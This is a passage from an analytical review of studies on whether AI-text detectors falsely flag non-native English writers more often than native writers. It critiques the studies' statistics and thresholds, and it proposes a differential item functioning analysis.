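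Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme on the English essays from 2023. It falsely flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays by non-native writers (23 per cent) and none of the 88 American essays by native writers. They present the 23 per cent as progress, since the seven original detectors had falsely flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays on average, and the best of them 48 per cent. But the difference between the two groups is still far larger than chance would produce.

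The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Liang and colleagues put their essays on GitHub in 2023, so a detector company could have trained on them since then. Plagramme scores each sentence separately, and the researchers averaged those scores to judge each essay, so their rates may differ from what a customer would see.

Perplexity does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Plagramme's scores for these English essays barely correlated with entropy. In the Czech data, the detectors' scores also correlated only weakly with entropy, with an average size of 0.2 or less. Some other feature of the TOEFL essays must have triggered Plagramme, but the researchers could not identify it because they could not see how the detector works.

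### Published abstracts

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (*PeerJ Computer Science*, 2025) compares native and non-native writers published in the same journals. It used 72 abstracts published by 2021, with four by native and four by non-native authors from each of nine journals. The study classified authors as native if their institutions were in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and as non-native if they worked in countries where English is neither an official language nor the majority language. It excluded teams that mixed the two.

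GPTZero flagged none of the 36 abstracts by native authors or the 36 by non-native authors. ZeroGPT flagged 7 native and 5 non-native abstracts, while DetectGPT, an online tool, flagged 10 native and 13 non-native. In each group, 16 abstracts were flagged by at least one of the three detectors. The differences between the groups run in opposite directions for ZeroGPT and DetectGPT, and both are small enough to be due to chance.

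Balancing the groups by journal largely removes genre and topic as explanations, but the sample could easily miss a moderate gap. Published abstracts have also been through review and often editing, which may remove the features that trigger detectors in student essays. An author's workplace is also a rough guide to first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticize a similar study, arguing that many authors at American institutions grew up or trained in non-English settings. Counting such authors as native writers would tend to make any real gap look smaller.

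A difference did appear after ChatGPT and Gemini each polished the abstracts for readability. GPTZero gave the polished non-native abstracts an average AI probability of 45 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the native ones (p = 0.036). It rated 25 per cent of the non-native versions as entirely AI-written, compared with 11 per cent of the native ones. Researchers who used AI only to improve their English could therefore be accused of having written nothing themselves.

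This evidence is weak, however. The significance test treats the 144 polished texts as independent, although they consist of two versions of each of 72 abstracts. The other two detectors showed no significant difference.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the detectors, because the figure for the same TOEFL essays fell from 61 per cent in 2023 to 23 per cent in the later test with Plagramme. Liang and colleagues noted that most of the detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, and warned that newer ones might behave differently. The language and the choice of texts evidently matter too, since Plagramme showed a gap of 23 points on the English essays but only 1 point on the main Czech sample.

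Errors and editing could explain part of that variation. If a limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable and mistakes make it less predictable, a perplexity-based detector would be most likely to wrongly flag writers who use plain words correctly. TOEFL essays from a forum might be written this way, especially if teachers had corrected them. The Czech students' essays were not, since they contained frequent errors. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing flag rates for native and non-native essays with similar numbers of mistakes.

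Comparing adult learners with native schoolchildren can exaggerate the gap between non-native and native writers, because schoolchildren make spelling mistakes and write less predictably than older pupils. A comparison with native adults who took the same test would be closer to conditions at a university, where both groups submit the same assignments.

A comparison without matching can show that a detector wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated more often for one group of writers than for another. If the texts resemble those an institution will screen, it also gives a reasonable estimate of the harm. Anyone who thinks a fair comparison requires only that all the texts be human-written can conclude that the detector is unfair on those texts. But the comparison cannot show whether first language, age, the task or the formatting caused the difference, so Stowe and colleagues used regression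 with statistical controls.

Equal false positive rates can also mislead. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of native essays with many errors and 10 per cent of native essays with few. For non-native essays, the rates are 4 and 20 per cent. If 500 of 1,000 native essays have many errors, the detector flags 60 of the 1,000. If 875 of 1,000 non-native essays have many errors, it also flags 60. Both groups have a false positive rate of 6 per cent, but a non-native writer is twice as likely to be falsely flagged as a native writer whose essay has a similar number of errors.

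## Regression studies with statistical controls

Regression can compare learners of English with other writers whose texts are similar in length, predictability or other measured features. Two large studies have applied it to detectors. They come closer to a DIF analysis than the direct comparisons do, although neither matches writers on essay quality.

### Sixteen detectors on American school essays

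In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Some of the detectors are versions of the same program trained on different texts. English-language learners wrote 10,664 of the essays. The researchers merged three public collections, PERSUADE 2.0, ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE, and removed duplicates and essays with missing demographic details.

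For each detector, Stowe and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict which of these human-written essays it falsely flagged. The predictors were the writer's learner status, gender, race (white or non-white) and economic disadvantage, and the essay's length in words and perplexity under the language model OPT-IML. With 16 detectors and four writer attributes, they had 64 results to test, so they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.00016. They also used dominance analysis, which estimates each predictor's share of what the regression explains, and treated a share above 5 per cent as meaningful.

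Before any adjustment, 12 of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays a higher average score. After adjustment, ten detectors were significantly harsher on learners and two on other pupils. Only the first four detectors in this table had both a significant result against learners and a share above 5 per cent.

| Detector | Human texts flagged in benchmark | Raw gap in average score (learners minus others) | Adjusted odds ratio for learners | Share of what the regression explains |
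|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostbuster | 34% | +0.143 | 2.57 | 6.5% |
| ZipPy | 58% | +0.135 | 1.33 | 14.8% |
| BiScope (trained on essays) | 14% | +0.016 | 1.32 | 5.3% |
| DeTeCtive (trained on MAGE) | 14% | +0.180 | 1.28 | 79.1% |
| Binoculars | 12% | +0.010 | 1.61 | 0.5% |
| RADAR | 26% | −0.006 | 1.60 | 0.8% |
| Desklib | 2% | +0.001 | 1.32 | 0.04% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with Falcon) | 31% | −0.003 | 0.82 | 1.1% |

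The odds ratios are calculated from the published coefficients and assume that the regression coded learner status as 0 or 1. Stowe and colleagues conclude that most detectors are more likely to flag learners, but that the effect is typically small.

The 5 per cent rule and the ETS size classes pick out different detectors. Ghostbuster's odds ratio converts to 2.2 on the ETS scale, large enough for class C, while those of Binoculars and RADAR convert to 1.1, large enough for class B. All the others are below 1, including three of the four that Stowe and colleagues single out. The results differ because a predictor's share depends on how much the other predictors explain. Binoculars uses perplexity, so perplexity probably accounts for most of what the regression can explain about its flags, leaving little for learner status even if learners' odds of a flag are 60 per cent higher.

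A large share of the explained variation can still be a small amount, because the regressions explained little for any detector. Their pseudo-R², a rough counterpart to the share of variation explained, was about 0.2 or less. DeTeCtive's figures are especially hard to reconcile, since a raw gap of 0.18 and a 79 per cent share seem too big for an odds ratio of 1.28. The coefficients may be on some other scale, so the ETS sizes are only a rough guide.

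### What the controls remove

Adjustment did not always shrink the gap. RADAR gave learners slightly lower scores on average, yet after adjustment their odds of being flagged were 1.6 times those of other pupils. Something else associated with being a learner must have lowered their scores, possibly shorter essays or grammatical errors that raise perplexity. The adjusted result compares learners with other pupils who have the same values on length, perplexity and the other predictors, and few learners may resemble those pupils. The raw gap is therefore the relevant measure for a school that wants to know whether RADAR would wrongly flag learners more often than other pupils.

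With other detectors, controlling for perplexity may hide part of the effect, because low perplexity may be why a learner's essay gets flagged. Fitting each regression with and without perplexity would show how much of the gap depends on it. The ten significant results that remain suggest that predictability is not the whole explanation. But OPT-IML's perplexity only approximates what each detector measures, so some of the effect of predictability may remain after the adjustment.

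The regressions don't control for the prompt, the pupil's grade, the quality of the essay or the collection it came from. The last omission could matter a good deal, because ELLIPSE contains only learners' essays. PERSUADE and ASAP together have at most 5,981 essays by learners, so at least 4,683 of the 10,664 learners' essays, or 44 per cent, must come from ELLIPSE alone. If its prompts or formatting differ from those of the other collections, the difference would appear in the regression as an effect of being a learner. This can easily happen, as the non-breaking spaces in the Czech essays show.

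### Thresholds that flag too many people

Stowe and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged human texts at about the same rate as it missed AI texts. They chose the thresholds using OUTFOX, a benchmark that pairs PERSUADE essays with AI-written ones. Equalising the error rates treats the detectors alike and produces plenty of flags to analyse, but it poorly reflects how an institution would use detectors.

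The false positive rates in the table follow from the paper's figures for precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, which here means the share of AI texts that the detector catches. With equal numbers of human and AI texts,

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For Ghostbuster this is 0.606 × 0.362 ÷ 0.638, or 34 per cent. Desklib is the only one of the 16 detectors with a rate below 5 per cent. Turnitin aims for a rate below 1 per cent, and checked its detector against that target by testing it on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT.

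Six of the detectors did worse than chance on this benchmark, because they tended to give human texts higher scores than AI texts. Two of the four clearest findings of bias involve detectors in this group, ZipPy and the MAGE version of DeTeCtive, which schools should not use on such essays even if they were unbiased.

A gap at one threshold may also be absent at another. Basu and colleagues found an 8-point gap with Desklib, using its default threshold and essays from ASAP 2.0. Stowe and colleagues' essays include the same collection, but their raw gap for Desklib is only 0.001. The threshold probably explains much of the difference, since Stowe and colleagues used one that flagged about 2 per cent of human texts in the benchmark.

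Stowe and colleagues also report that more accurate detectors tended to have a lower pseudo-R² (r = −0.49) and suggest that better detectors may be less biased. But pseudo-R² also includes what length and perplexity explain, so it does not measure bias against any group. With only 16 detectors, the correlation also just misses the usual significance level (p = 0.06).

### Human annotators

To see whether people have the same biases, Stowe and colleagues assembled 800 texts, half written by pupils and half by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the model the first 20 tokens of a pupil's essay and told it to continue in the style of a school student, including spelling mistakes. Three professionals with experience in deepfake detection each judged between 232 and 317 of the texts without knowing the purpose of the study.

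Their accuracy was 49, 45 and 53 per cent, about the same as chance. None showed a significant difference by learner status, gender, race or economic disadvantage. All three labelled other pupils' essays as AI-written more often than learners' essays, by 1, 13 and 2 percentage points.

Stowe and colleagues suggest that people may introduce less bias than detectors do, but random guessing would also be unbiased. The samples were also small. If an annotator judged 135 human essays, half of them by learners, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would extend about 17 points either side of the estimate, a margin larger than the raw gap for nearly every detector. The result does suggest that a teacher who rereads a flagged essay without other evidence is unlikely to catch the detector's mistakes.

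### Proficiency and language environment in ICNALE

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, used essays from ICNALE, a collection of English writing by learners in Asia and some native speakers. Each of 2,569 writers wrote two short essays, one on banning smoking in restaurants and one on the importance of part-time jobs. Using the same prompts for everyone avoids the mismatch in prompts that affects most of the direct comparisons. Li and Wan then had 12 language models answer the same prompts while imitating writers with the same backgrounds, which produced 61,656 AI texts to compare with the 5,138 human ones.

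Li and Wan ran ten detectors, with thresholds set to flag 5 per cent of human texts, and asked how four attributes of the writer affected accuracy: proficiency, gender, academic field and language environment. Language environment distinguishes native speakers, people who learned English as a second language and people who learned it as a foreign language. Li and Wan calculated each detector's accuracy for every combination of the four attributes and fitted a regression that gave larger groups more weight. They then removed one attribute at a time and tested whether the regression fitted significantly worse without it.

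Proficiency had a significant effect on all ten detectors, language environment on nine, academic field on five, and gender on none. When Li and Wan compared men and women without controlling for the other attributes, they found tiny but significant differences for nine detectors. Binoculars, for example, was 94.1 per cent accurate for women and 94.3 per cent for men. Those tests treated tens of thousands of texts as separate observations, so almost any difference would have been significant.

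Li and Wan warn that detectors may unfairly penalise certain groups of writers. But their accuracy figures combine human and AI texts, so a low figure could mean false accusations or missed AI texts. For two detectors, readers can work out which from the appendix. On texts with native-speaker profiles, Binoculars was 87.5 per cent accurate against each of five language models. Getting the same figure for all five suggests that it caught nearly all the AI texts and that its errors were false flags. If half the texts in each comparison were human, the 12.5 per cent error rate means that it flagged 25 per cent of the native speakers' essays.

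FastDetectLLM, which scores a text by how highly a language model ranks its words, had the opposite problem. Its accuracy was at or just below 50 per cent against almost every model, which is what we would expect if it caught almost no AI texts. Any shortfall below 50 per cent would then come from human texts wrongly flagged as AI, so we can infer the false positive rates from it.

| Writers | Number | Binoculars | FastDetectLLM |
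|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary (A2) | 470 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Lower intermediate (B1, lower half) | 914 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Intermediate (B1, upper half) | 881 | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Upper intermediate (B2) | 231 | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Native speakers | 73 | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The two columns average 4.9 and 5.0 per cent when weighted by the number of writers. Li and Wan set their thresholds at 5 per cent, so these averages are good evidence that the calculation is right.

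Binoculars therefore flagged native speakers much more often than learners, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found with other detectors, and it flagged more proficient learners more often than less proficient ones. Mistakes may have made the weaker learners' essays less predictable, as they seem to have done in the Czech study. FastDetectLLM flagged some learners and apparently no native speakers. Li and Wan report significant effects of proficiency and language environment for both detectors, although the effects on native speakers run in opposite directions.

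The native-speaker figures rest on only 146 essays, so the 25 per cent for Binoculars could plausibly be from about 18 to 32 per cent. The same 73 people make up both the top proficiency level and the whole native-speaker category of language environment, so no calculation can separate the two effects. Li and Wan matched writers one to one on their other attributes to study gender and field, but they could not match native speakers with learners in this way because no learner has the native speakers' proficiency code.

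### The missing DIF analysis

Neither study tests whether the gap between learners and others changes with the quality of the writing, so both could have missed nonuniform DIF. Stowe and colleagues control for perplexity, which is hard to defend as a fair attribute. Li and Wan treat proficiency as a possible source of bias but don't use it to match learners with native speakers. Both studies rely mainly on significance tests and give no confidence intervals for the size of the effect.

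Nobody appears to have published a DIF analysis of an AI-text detector. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web in December 2026 found none. The closest result was *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which uses language models to predict from an exam question's wording whether it will show DIF.

### Choosing essays and a threshold

The American school collections could support such an analysis if each essay used has a quality rating from a human reader and a date before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Stowe and colleagues report neither ratings nor dates, so an analyst would have to check the collections' own records and drop any essay that doesn't meet both conditions. Many of the essays probably have ratings, since the papers that introduced ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE describe them as collections for assessing writing quality and proficiency.

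The analyst should also keep only prompts that both learners and other pupils answered, and convert every essay to the same plain formatting. Restricting the prompts might exclude much of ELLIPSE. Without ELLIPSE, about 4,200 to 6,000 learner essays would remain.

Some companies may already have trained their detectors on these essays. In November 2026 GPTZero reported that version 5.0 of its detector flagged none of 10,402 PERSUADE essays, including 914 by English learners and 8,984 by other pupils. The essays came from a "held-out" part of the collection that the company had not used in training, which suggests that it did train on the rest. If so, a test of GPTZero on the whole collection would partly use the detector's own training data.

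GPTZero's result is encouraging for learners, but a DIF analysis cannot compare the two groups because neither had any flags. With no flags in 914 texts by learners, their true rate could still be as high as 0.33 per cent. With none in 8,984 texts by other pupils, the rate for that group could be as high as 0.03 per cent. Both rates would be low, but one group's risk could be ten times the other's.

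For a detector that flags some essays, the analyst should choose a threshold that an institution might use, such as one that flags 1 per cent of essays by pupils who are not learners. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) similarly compares groups of writers at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The analyst should set the threshold on one batch of essays and test the detector on another, so that chance features of the first batch do not affect the result.

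ICNALE is too small for this analysis, because at a 1 per cent rate a detector would flag only one or two essays by its native speakers. The GRE essays that Jiang and colleagues at ETS used would be a better source of adult writing, since test takers answer the same prompts and raters score every essay. ETS would probably have to do the analysis itself.

### From the raw gap to the matched one

The results should report the unmatched gap first, because it shows how many more false accusations learners would face than native writers. The analyst can then match on prompt, quality and length, adding one at a time. Prompt should come first because, unlike quality and length, it does not depend on how well the pupil writes English.

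In an invented example, the detector flags 110 of 5,000 essays by learners (2.2 per cent) and 300 of 30,000 essays by other pupils (1 per cent).

| Essays matched on | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | ETS size | ETS class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.23 | 1.79–2.78 | 1.88 | Impact, so no class |
| Prompt | 1.95 | 1.56–2.44 | 1.57 | C |
| Prompt and quality | 1.60 | 1.26–2.02 | 1.10 | B |
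| Prompt, quality and length | 1.30 | 1.03–1.64 | 0.62 | A |

A detector company could quote the last row and truthfully say that DIF was negligible, while a wrongly accused learner could point out that learners' essays were still more than twice as likely to be flagged. Publishing every row would let readers see which differences account for the gap and decide which ones matter.

Logistic regression can produce the matched rows and also test for nonuniform DIF:

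ln(π / (1 − π)) = prompt effect + quality effect + β1 × length + β2G + β3(G × quality)

As before, π is the probability of a flag and G marks the focal group, here the learners. Entering the quality ratings as categories avoids assuming linearity. Ratings from different collections may use different scales, so matching should take place within each collection.

The interaction is harder to estimate than the overall gap. If the flags in the example split evenly between weaker and stronger essays, each half would have only 55 flags for learners. The odds ratio in one half would then have to be about 1.5 times the odds ratio in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. Finding no significant nonuniform DIF would therefore not rule out a moderate amount of it.

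### A combined detector score

The 16 detectors in Stowe and colleagues' study agreed little with one another. Only 5.5 per cent of pairs had correlations above 0.6, mostly versions of the same program, and none exceeded 0.8. Matching essays on the verdicts of other detectors hides any bias that the detectors share. Detectors that agree so little may not share much bias, which might make this kind of matching more defensible.

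The combined score would be reliable enough to use even if the detectors agreed only weakly. If 15 detectors had an average correlation of just 0.2, their combined score would have a reliability of about 0.79. But on human essays it would measure whatever the detectors respond to in common, such as predictability or length, rather than authorship. Six of the detectors also tend to score human texts above AI texts, so including them would make the combined score even harder to interpret.

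A combined score could still be useful as a supplementary check. If a gap remained after matching on it, the detector under test would probably be reacting to something the other detectors ignore, but the check would be inconclusive if the gap disappeared.

### Other thresholds and a review by linguists

The analyst should repeat the procedure at several thresholds, such as false positive rates of 5, 1 and 0.1 per cent for pupils who are not English learners. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does not compare native and non-native writers, but it does report how often the detectors GPTZero and Pangram flagged pre-ChatGPT admissions essays at a range of settings. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the study both lowered the required confidence and counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use.

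At the strictest threshold, the estimates will be imprecise. If the rates in the invented example fell to a tenth, learners would receive 11 flags and other pupils 30. The unmatched odds ratio would still be about 2.2, but its confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 4.4, and matching would widen it further. The same table should therefore appear for every threshold.

Linguists should then read the flagged essays, even if the matched result is only class A, because the features used for matching may be what triggers the flags. They could compare each flagged learner essay with an unflagged one on the same prompt, with the same rating and a similar length. They should not know which essay was flagged, or they may find reasons to support the detector's verdict. Pairing flagged learner essays with flagged essays by other pupils would also help show whether the detector reacts to the same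 features in both groups.

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* proposes highlighting words that predict DIF to help reviewers of exam questions, and the same could be done for essays. Most of the words in that study seemed to reflect legitimate parts of the subject being tested. Reviewers of a detector could not accept a word that predicts false flags on those grounds, because all the essays are human-written. If they suspected a cause, such as stock phrases that learners had memorised, the analyst could test that explanation by predicting which essays in a new batch the detector would flag, and recording the predictions before running it.

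## Experiments on what moves a detector's score

The comparisons and regressions all involve different groups of writers, so unmeasured differences in schooling, task or formatting could explain part of any gap between them. An experiment can instead change the language of a text while keeping its author and content the same. This can identify which features of non-native writers' prose raise or lower a score, but not how often detectors flag their work in practice.

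### Manuscripts before and after editing

Park and colleagues used 135,389 documents from 2018 to 2025 from Wordvice, a company whose native-speaking editors correct English documents by non-native writers. Each document had an original and an edited version. About half came through the company's academic service and more than a third through its admissions service. The company let editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors, such as a wrong verb ending, but not to rewrite. Nearly every flag on either version of the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 is an error.

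The editors changed a good deal of wording but little else. In the median document, the text they deleted and added came to 17.5 per cent of the original length. In a sample of 6,000 documents, words became slightly longer on average and sentences slightly shorter.

A detector that responded only to authorship would treat the two versions alike. Most of the 13 detectors did not. Some rated the original as more like AI, and others the edited version. The paper gives two sets of figures for what it describes as the same 2018–2022 documents and does not explain the difference. The table shows both sets for six of the detectors, as the percentage of documents flagged before and after editing.

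| Detector | Main results | Second set of results |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 → 31.6 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| LastDE+ | 19.9 → 27.3 | 19.5 → 26.4 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 → 93.9 | 92.7 → 94.4 |
| RADAR | 88.3 → 86.4 | 75.8 → 70.1 |
| MAGE | 16.7 → 7.6 | 21.9 → 8.9 |
| DiVeye | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.1 → 0.9 |

Only DiVeye's change reverses direction between the two sets, and DiVeye flags very few documents in either. For the other detectors, the direction of the change is fairly certain, but its size is not. RADAR's fall, for example, is three times as large in the second set.

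Treating the originals as the focal group and the edited versions as the reference group gives a rough idea of the effect's size. In the main results, the odds of a flag from MAGE are 2.4 times as high for the originals, which is 2.1 on the ETS scale and large enough for class C. Fast-DetectGPT flags the edited versions more often, but its odds ratio of 0.73, or −0.74 on the ETS scale, is small enough for class A. The two versions share an author, a topic and an argument, so this comparison isolates the effect of language better than matching on recorded variables could.

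Heavier editing generally produced larger score changes. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4 per cent of the variation in any detector's score changes, so the scores of two equally edited documents could change by very different amounts.

The effects also shrank after ChatGPT appeared. In the second set of results, editing lowered MAGE's flag rate by 13.0 percentage points before 2023 and by 3.1 points afterwards. Some later authors had probably used AI to polish their drafts, which would have left the editors less to correct. If so, a flag on a later document may not be an error.

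Wordvice supplied the data and employs one of the three authors. It sells editing, so it has an interest in whether editing prevents flags. The results do little to support its business, however, since editing worsened the outcome with several detectors. A more important limit is that the study has no manuscripts by native writers. An editor who corrects a learner's sentences keeps much of their structure, so the edited version differs from what a native author would have written.

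### What a cut-off of 0.5 means

Park and colleagues used 13 off-the-shelf detectors but set many of the thresholds themselves. Most of the detectors produce raw scores on their own scales, so the researchers converted these to a common scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. They caution that the absolute false positive rates depend on this choice.

For some detectors, the formula that converts raw output into a score determines the result. The log-likelihood detector's formula gives a score of 0.5 at a perplexity of about 148, so the detector flags any text more predictable than that. The average manuscript's score corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, so a false positive rate of 99.8 per cent was almost inevitable. That rate does not show how the method would perform with a sensible threshold.

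The formula that Park and colleagues print for converting Binoculars ratios to AI scores gives higher scores to higher ratios, which is the wrong way round. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the detector, treats a low ratio as a sign of AI and flags texts below 0.901. Human texts average about 1. One of the paper's examples, a GPT-4 passage about a capybara that studies astrophysics, has a ratio of 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flags it. The printed formula turns 0.73 into an AI score of 0.21, which would pass the passage as human. Unless Park and colleagues inverted the ratio beforehand, their false positive rate of 0.0 per cent is no evidence that Binoculars is safe for non-native writers.

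Park and colleagues argue that the changes after editing do not depend on the threshold, because the same threshold applies to both versions. This is true of changes in scores, but changes in flags depend on how many documents score close enough to the threshold to cross it. Log-rank, for example, had already flagged every original, so editing could not raise its flag rate.

### Changing the brief instead of the writer

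Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, held authorship fixed by comparing machine-written texts with each other. Four language models wrote Russian articles for 45 tasks under a neutral brief, a brief with strict editorial rules, and a brief with instructions to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko scored every article with four procedures and compared articles that the same model had written for the same task.

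| Procedure | Change when the brief said to avoid machine features | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Style index, 0 to 100 | −1.77 | Less machine-like |
| Trained classifier, 0 to 1 | −0.094 | Less machine-like |
| Average surprise under a Russian language model | +0.114 | Less machine-like |
| Language model acting as judge, 0 to 100 | +0.52 | More machine-like |

All four changes were larger than chance would readily produce, and Kirichenko concludes that the procedures do not measure one common property. The judge's scores are weak evidence for this, because they moved by half a point on a 100-point scale and about 86 per cent of them took one of two values. The classifier's figure also comes from a single genre and is based on 120 pairs of articles, compared with 359 for the other procedures.

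Formatting affected the results more than the table's wording suggests. When Kirichenko removed the structural features from the style index, the change became +2.03, so the remaining features made the articles look more machine-like. In one article, deleting the markers for bold type changed no words but did change which lines the software treated as headings. The classifier's estimated probability that a machine had written the article fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23.

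The strict editorial brief raised the style index by 3.28 points and the classifier's probability by 0.052. If people respond to rules as these models did, a student who follows a rigid essay template will look more like a machine than one who writes freely. Kirichenko suggests that part of a measured gap between groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. This is a reason to match writers on the task, though an experiment on machine text cannot measure the effect's size in people.

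Kirichenko's classifier also made more errors on formal human prose. Across 18 train-test splits, its median false positive rate was 6.6 per cent on scientific texts and 3.8 per cent on human texts overall. All the texts marked as formal were scientific papers, so the higher rate could reflect either formality or genre. The rate was 3.4 per cent on translated prose, which might share some features with second-language writing.

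### Typicality inside a trained detector

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Alexander Smirnov tries to explain why detectors flag formal prose. Developers build a detector from a general language model, which has already learned how predictable different kinds of text are. Smirnov argues that training the model on labelled texts mostly amplifies this existing measure of predictability, or typicality, and that whatever else the model learns from the training works poorly on text from AI models absent from the training data.

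A neural network represents a text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Smirnov found the direction in this space along which human texts become more predictable for a model called ELECTRA. A second direction runs from the average human text to the average AI text. The two directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

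Several experiments support the claim that typicality accounts for most of a detector's performance on unfamiliar AI models. They measure performance with AUROC, the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A fully trained detector reached 0.831 on unfamiliar models, and a simple classifier on top of the untrained network reached 0.752. About three-quarters of the detector's advantage over guessing was therefore available before it had learned anything about AI text.

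Smirnov then matched AI and human texts on typicality inside the network, and detection of text from unfamiliar models fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Matching on perplexity under a separate language model reduced it only to 0.83. Detection of AI text similar to the training data stayed at 0.99 even after matching. Trained detectors evidently learn other signs of AI text, but those signs are specific to particular models.

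In the most direct test, Smirnov changed the AI texts by raising the language model's "temperature", which makes it choose unlikely words more often. Of 100 AI texts that the detector had caught, 86 then passed as human. Meanwhile, the median formal essay by a native writer received an AI score of 99.5 per cent.

The results from edited manuscripts only partly fit this account. Editing raised the average scores of all four detectors that compute scores directly from word statistics, which suggests that it made the prose more predictable. A trained detector that amplified typicality should then have flagged more of the edited text. RoBERTa did, but MAGE and RADAR flagged less. Yet *MAGE* (2023), the paper that introduced the MAGE detector, reports that the human texts it wrongly flagged were concentrated at low perplexity, so the detector does respond to predictability.

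Smirnov could reply that typicality inside MAGE's network may differ from the predictability that outside models measure, but that would make the theory hard to test without access to the network. Park and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that some classifiers have also learned to treat certain features of unedited learner prose as signs of AI.

### The missing half of a likelihood ratio

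Smirnov also explains why predictable human writing is such a weak point for detectors that read word probabilities. The best possible test of whether an AI wrote a text x would use the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = Pr(x | AI) ÷ Pr(x | human)

A detector that relies on perplexity alone uses the text's probability under a reference model as a stand-in for how likely an AI would be to write it. It leaves out how likely a person would be to write the same text.

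Suppose an AI would write "The results are shown in the table below" 40 times in a million sentences, and people writing reports would do so equally often. The ratio is 1, and the sentence is no evidence either way. Suppose an AI would write "These results invite a richer conversation" 10 times in a million and people only once. The ratio is 10. A detector that looked only at the first probability would find the table sentence four times as suspicious, when the other one is the real evidence. (The frequencies are invented.)

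This hurts formal writers because they produce many sentences of the first kind. Smirnov measured how often each method gave a random formal human text a more machine-like score than a random informal one. A method that treated the two alike would do so 50 per cent of the time. The figure was 68 per cent for a plain likelihood score, 87 per cent for GLTR and 91 per cent for log-rank. It was 45 per cent for Binoculars and 33 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT, which both compare a text's likelihood with the value expected under a model. When Smirnov gradually added an estimate of the missing bottom half back to a likelihood score, the figure fell from 78 to 51 per cent.

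This correction does not remove the effect of language on a detector's score. Fast-DetectGPT did not tend to flag formal writers in Smirnov's test, but it flagged more of the Wordvice manuscripts after editing. In both detectors, a language model also estimates the bottom half, and its estimate may poorly reflect what a second-language writer would produce.

### Correcting learners' grammar

If typicality drives the score, correcting a learner's mistakes should make the essay look more like AI. Smirnov made minimal grammar corrections to essays by non-native writers, keeping their content and approximate length. The detector's AI score rose by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of that size would move an essay from 0.40 to at least 0.55, above a threshold of 0.5, although the student had written nearly all of it.

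The rise was about three times as large as for native writing that was already fluent, and edits to clean *New York Times* articles barely moved the score. Smirnov takes this as evidence that the score rose because the writing became more typical, not because it was edited. The newspaper result is a limited control, since a published article needs little correction. If an AI program made the corrections, its wording could also account for some of the rise.

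Hans and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Binoculars and found no such effect. They used essays that learners had posted on EssayForum, a website for improving academic English, and grammar-corrected versions of the same essays. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67 per cent of both sets, so it wrongly flagged about one essay in 300, and the two sets of scores largely overlapped. The dataset dates from September 2022, before ChatGPT. The result shows that Binoculars was insensitive to corrections, but because there was no native comparison group, as with the Wordvice manuscripts, it does not show whether Binoculars treats learners and native speakers equally.

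Grammar correction makes prose more predictable, while the richer vocabulary that Liang and colleagues gave the TOEFL essays made them less predictable. Professional editors both correct grammar and enrich vocabulary, so their net effect on a manuscript's predictability depends on how many errors it had and how plain its vocabulary was.

### The writers most at risk in Smirnov's tests

Smirnov's detectors had their highest false positive rates on text by fluent, formal native writers. The table gives these rates for one ELECTRA detector at a threshold that catches 90 per cent of AI text from familiar sources.

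| Human texts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Formal student essays by native writers | 8.0% |
| Scientific papers | 7.1% |
| *New York Times* articles | 0.8% |
| Reddit answers | 0.5% |
| English exam essays by non-native writers | about 0.1% |
| Transcripts of African American English | about 0.1% |

The non-native essays come from FCE, a published collection of exam scripts by learners of English. Smirnov concludes that the detectors penalise formal prose rather than non-standard English. But the native student essays differ from the exam scripts in task and register as well as first language. The TOEFL essays and the American school essays were mismatched in a similar way, except that here the native writers are the more polished group.

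The rates also depend heavily on the threshold. When Smirnov lowered it until the ELECTRA detector caught 90 per cent of text from unfamiliar AI models, the detector flagged 46 per cent of the non-native exam essays. Training designed for fairness could keep that rate to 13 per cent or less in detectors built on two other models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, even without labelled examples of non-native writing. Smirnov calls non-native writers "protectable" because developers could train detectors this way, but a school that used such a detector might still falsely accuse one learner in eight.

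The false-positive rate for formal native essays remained at 45 per cent or more with all three models. Adding labelled examples of formal human writing to the training data reduced the rate for ELECTRA from 68 to 42 per cent. An aggressive version of this training lowered it to 14 per cent but raised the rate for non-native essays to 80 per cent.

### The trade-off with unfamiliar AI models

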